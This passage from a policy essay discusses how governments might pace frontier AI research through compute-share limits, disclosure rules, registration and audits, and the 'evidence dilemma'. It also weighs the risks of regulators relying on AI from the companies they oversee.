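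A fixed share would delay progress without lowering its long-run growth rate. Reducing the share from 66 to 20 per cent cuts the computing power for this research by a factor of 3.3. If a company's total computing power doubles every nine months, growth makes up the loss in about fifteen and a half months, and the amount available for research keeps doubling at the same rate. Slowing the growth itself would require a share that keeps shrinking or a limit on the amount of computing power. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adjustable cap is closer to the second approach.

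Any such limit also needs a definition of the research it restricts. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out that the simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one, so that companies can still use their computing power to make AI safer and to serve customers. In doubtful cases, they would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that should be restricted, because companies would have a strong reason to relabel restricted projects as permitted ones.

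Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI's actions, and how they divide their computing power. In early December 2026, such disclosure was still voluntary. Amodei was outlining a possible law, and researchers at the leading companies were discussing what to measure in setting a limit.

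### Acting before the evidence is complete

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI says governments face an "evidence dilemma". If they act on early evidence, their rules may turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for better evidence, they may act too late. The International AI Safety Report, which scientists led by Yoshua Bengio wrote for a group of governments, had already used the term in January 2025.

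The dilemma resembles Collingridge's, except that some of the missing evidence about AI already exists inside companies. The evaluation group METR had unusually good access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check most of the reasons for them. Access would not end the uncertainty either, because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of what METR had seen.

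In October 2026 Anna August proposed in the magazine *Noema* that governments introduce registration, deadlines for reporting incidents, and audits. Such rules suit the evidence dilemma because governments can adopt them before knowing which harms will matter most, and can use the evidence they produce in later decisions. Companies would have to spend time and money complying even if no serious harm appeared, but a government can repeal the rules more easily than it can undo a disaster. The rules would miss many people who modify released models at home, as would records of AI systems' ancestry. A register is also of little use if nobody has the power to act on the information in it, as with the steamboat inspections of 1838.

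Governments could use AI to shorten their own part of the lag. A program that read incoming reports could have flagged OpenAI's email to Services Australia within minutes, rather than the next day, when the inbox was checked. The Australian review recommends greater use of AI in cyber defence, since attackers will have it too. AI could also help a small regulator read thousands of incident reports or look for gaps in a company's safety records. It would help less with delays like the European Union's, where companies, standards bodies and member states had to agree on what the rules should require.

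The objection is that governments would depend more on the companies they regulate. An agency that uses a company's model to inspect that company may hesitate to suspend it, and the model may miss its own developer's mistakes. Officials who stop doing the work themselves may lose the skill to notice when the model is wrong. "Gradual Disempowerment," by Kulveit and colleagues, raises the longer-term worry that institutions which need fewer people may have less reason to serve them. An agency could limit its dependence by buying from several suppliers and regularly having staff do a sample of the work without AI. Both precautions would reduce the speed gains that made AI attractive.
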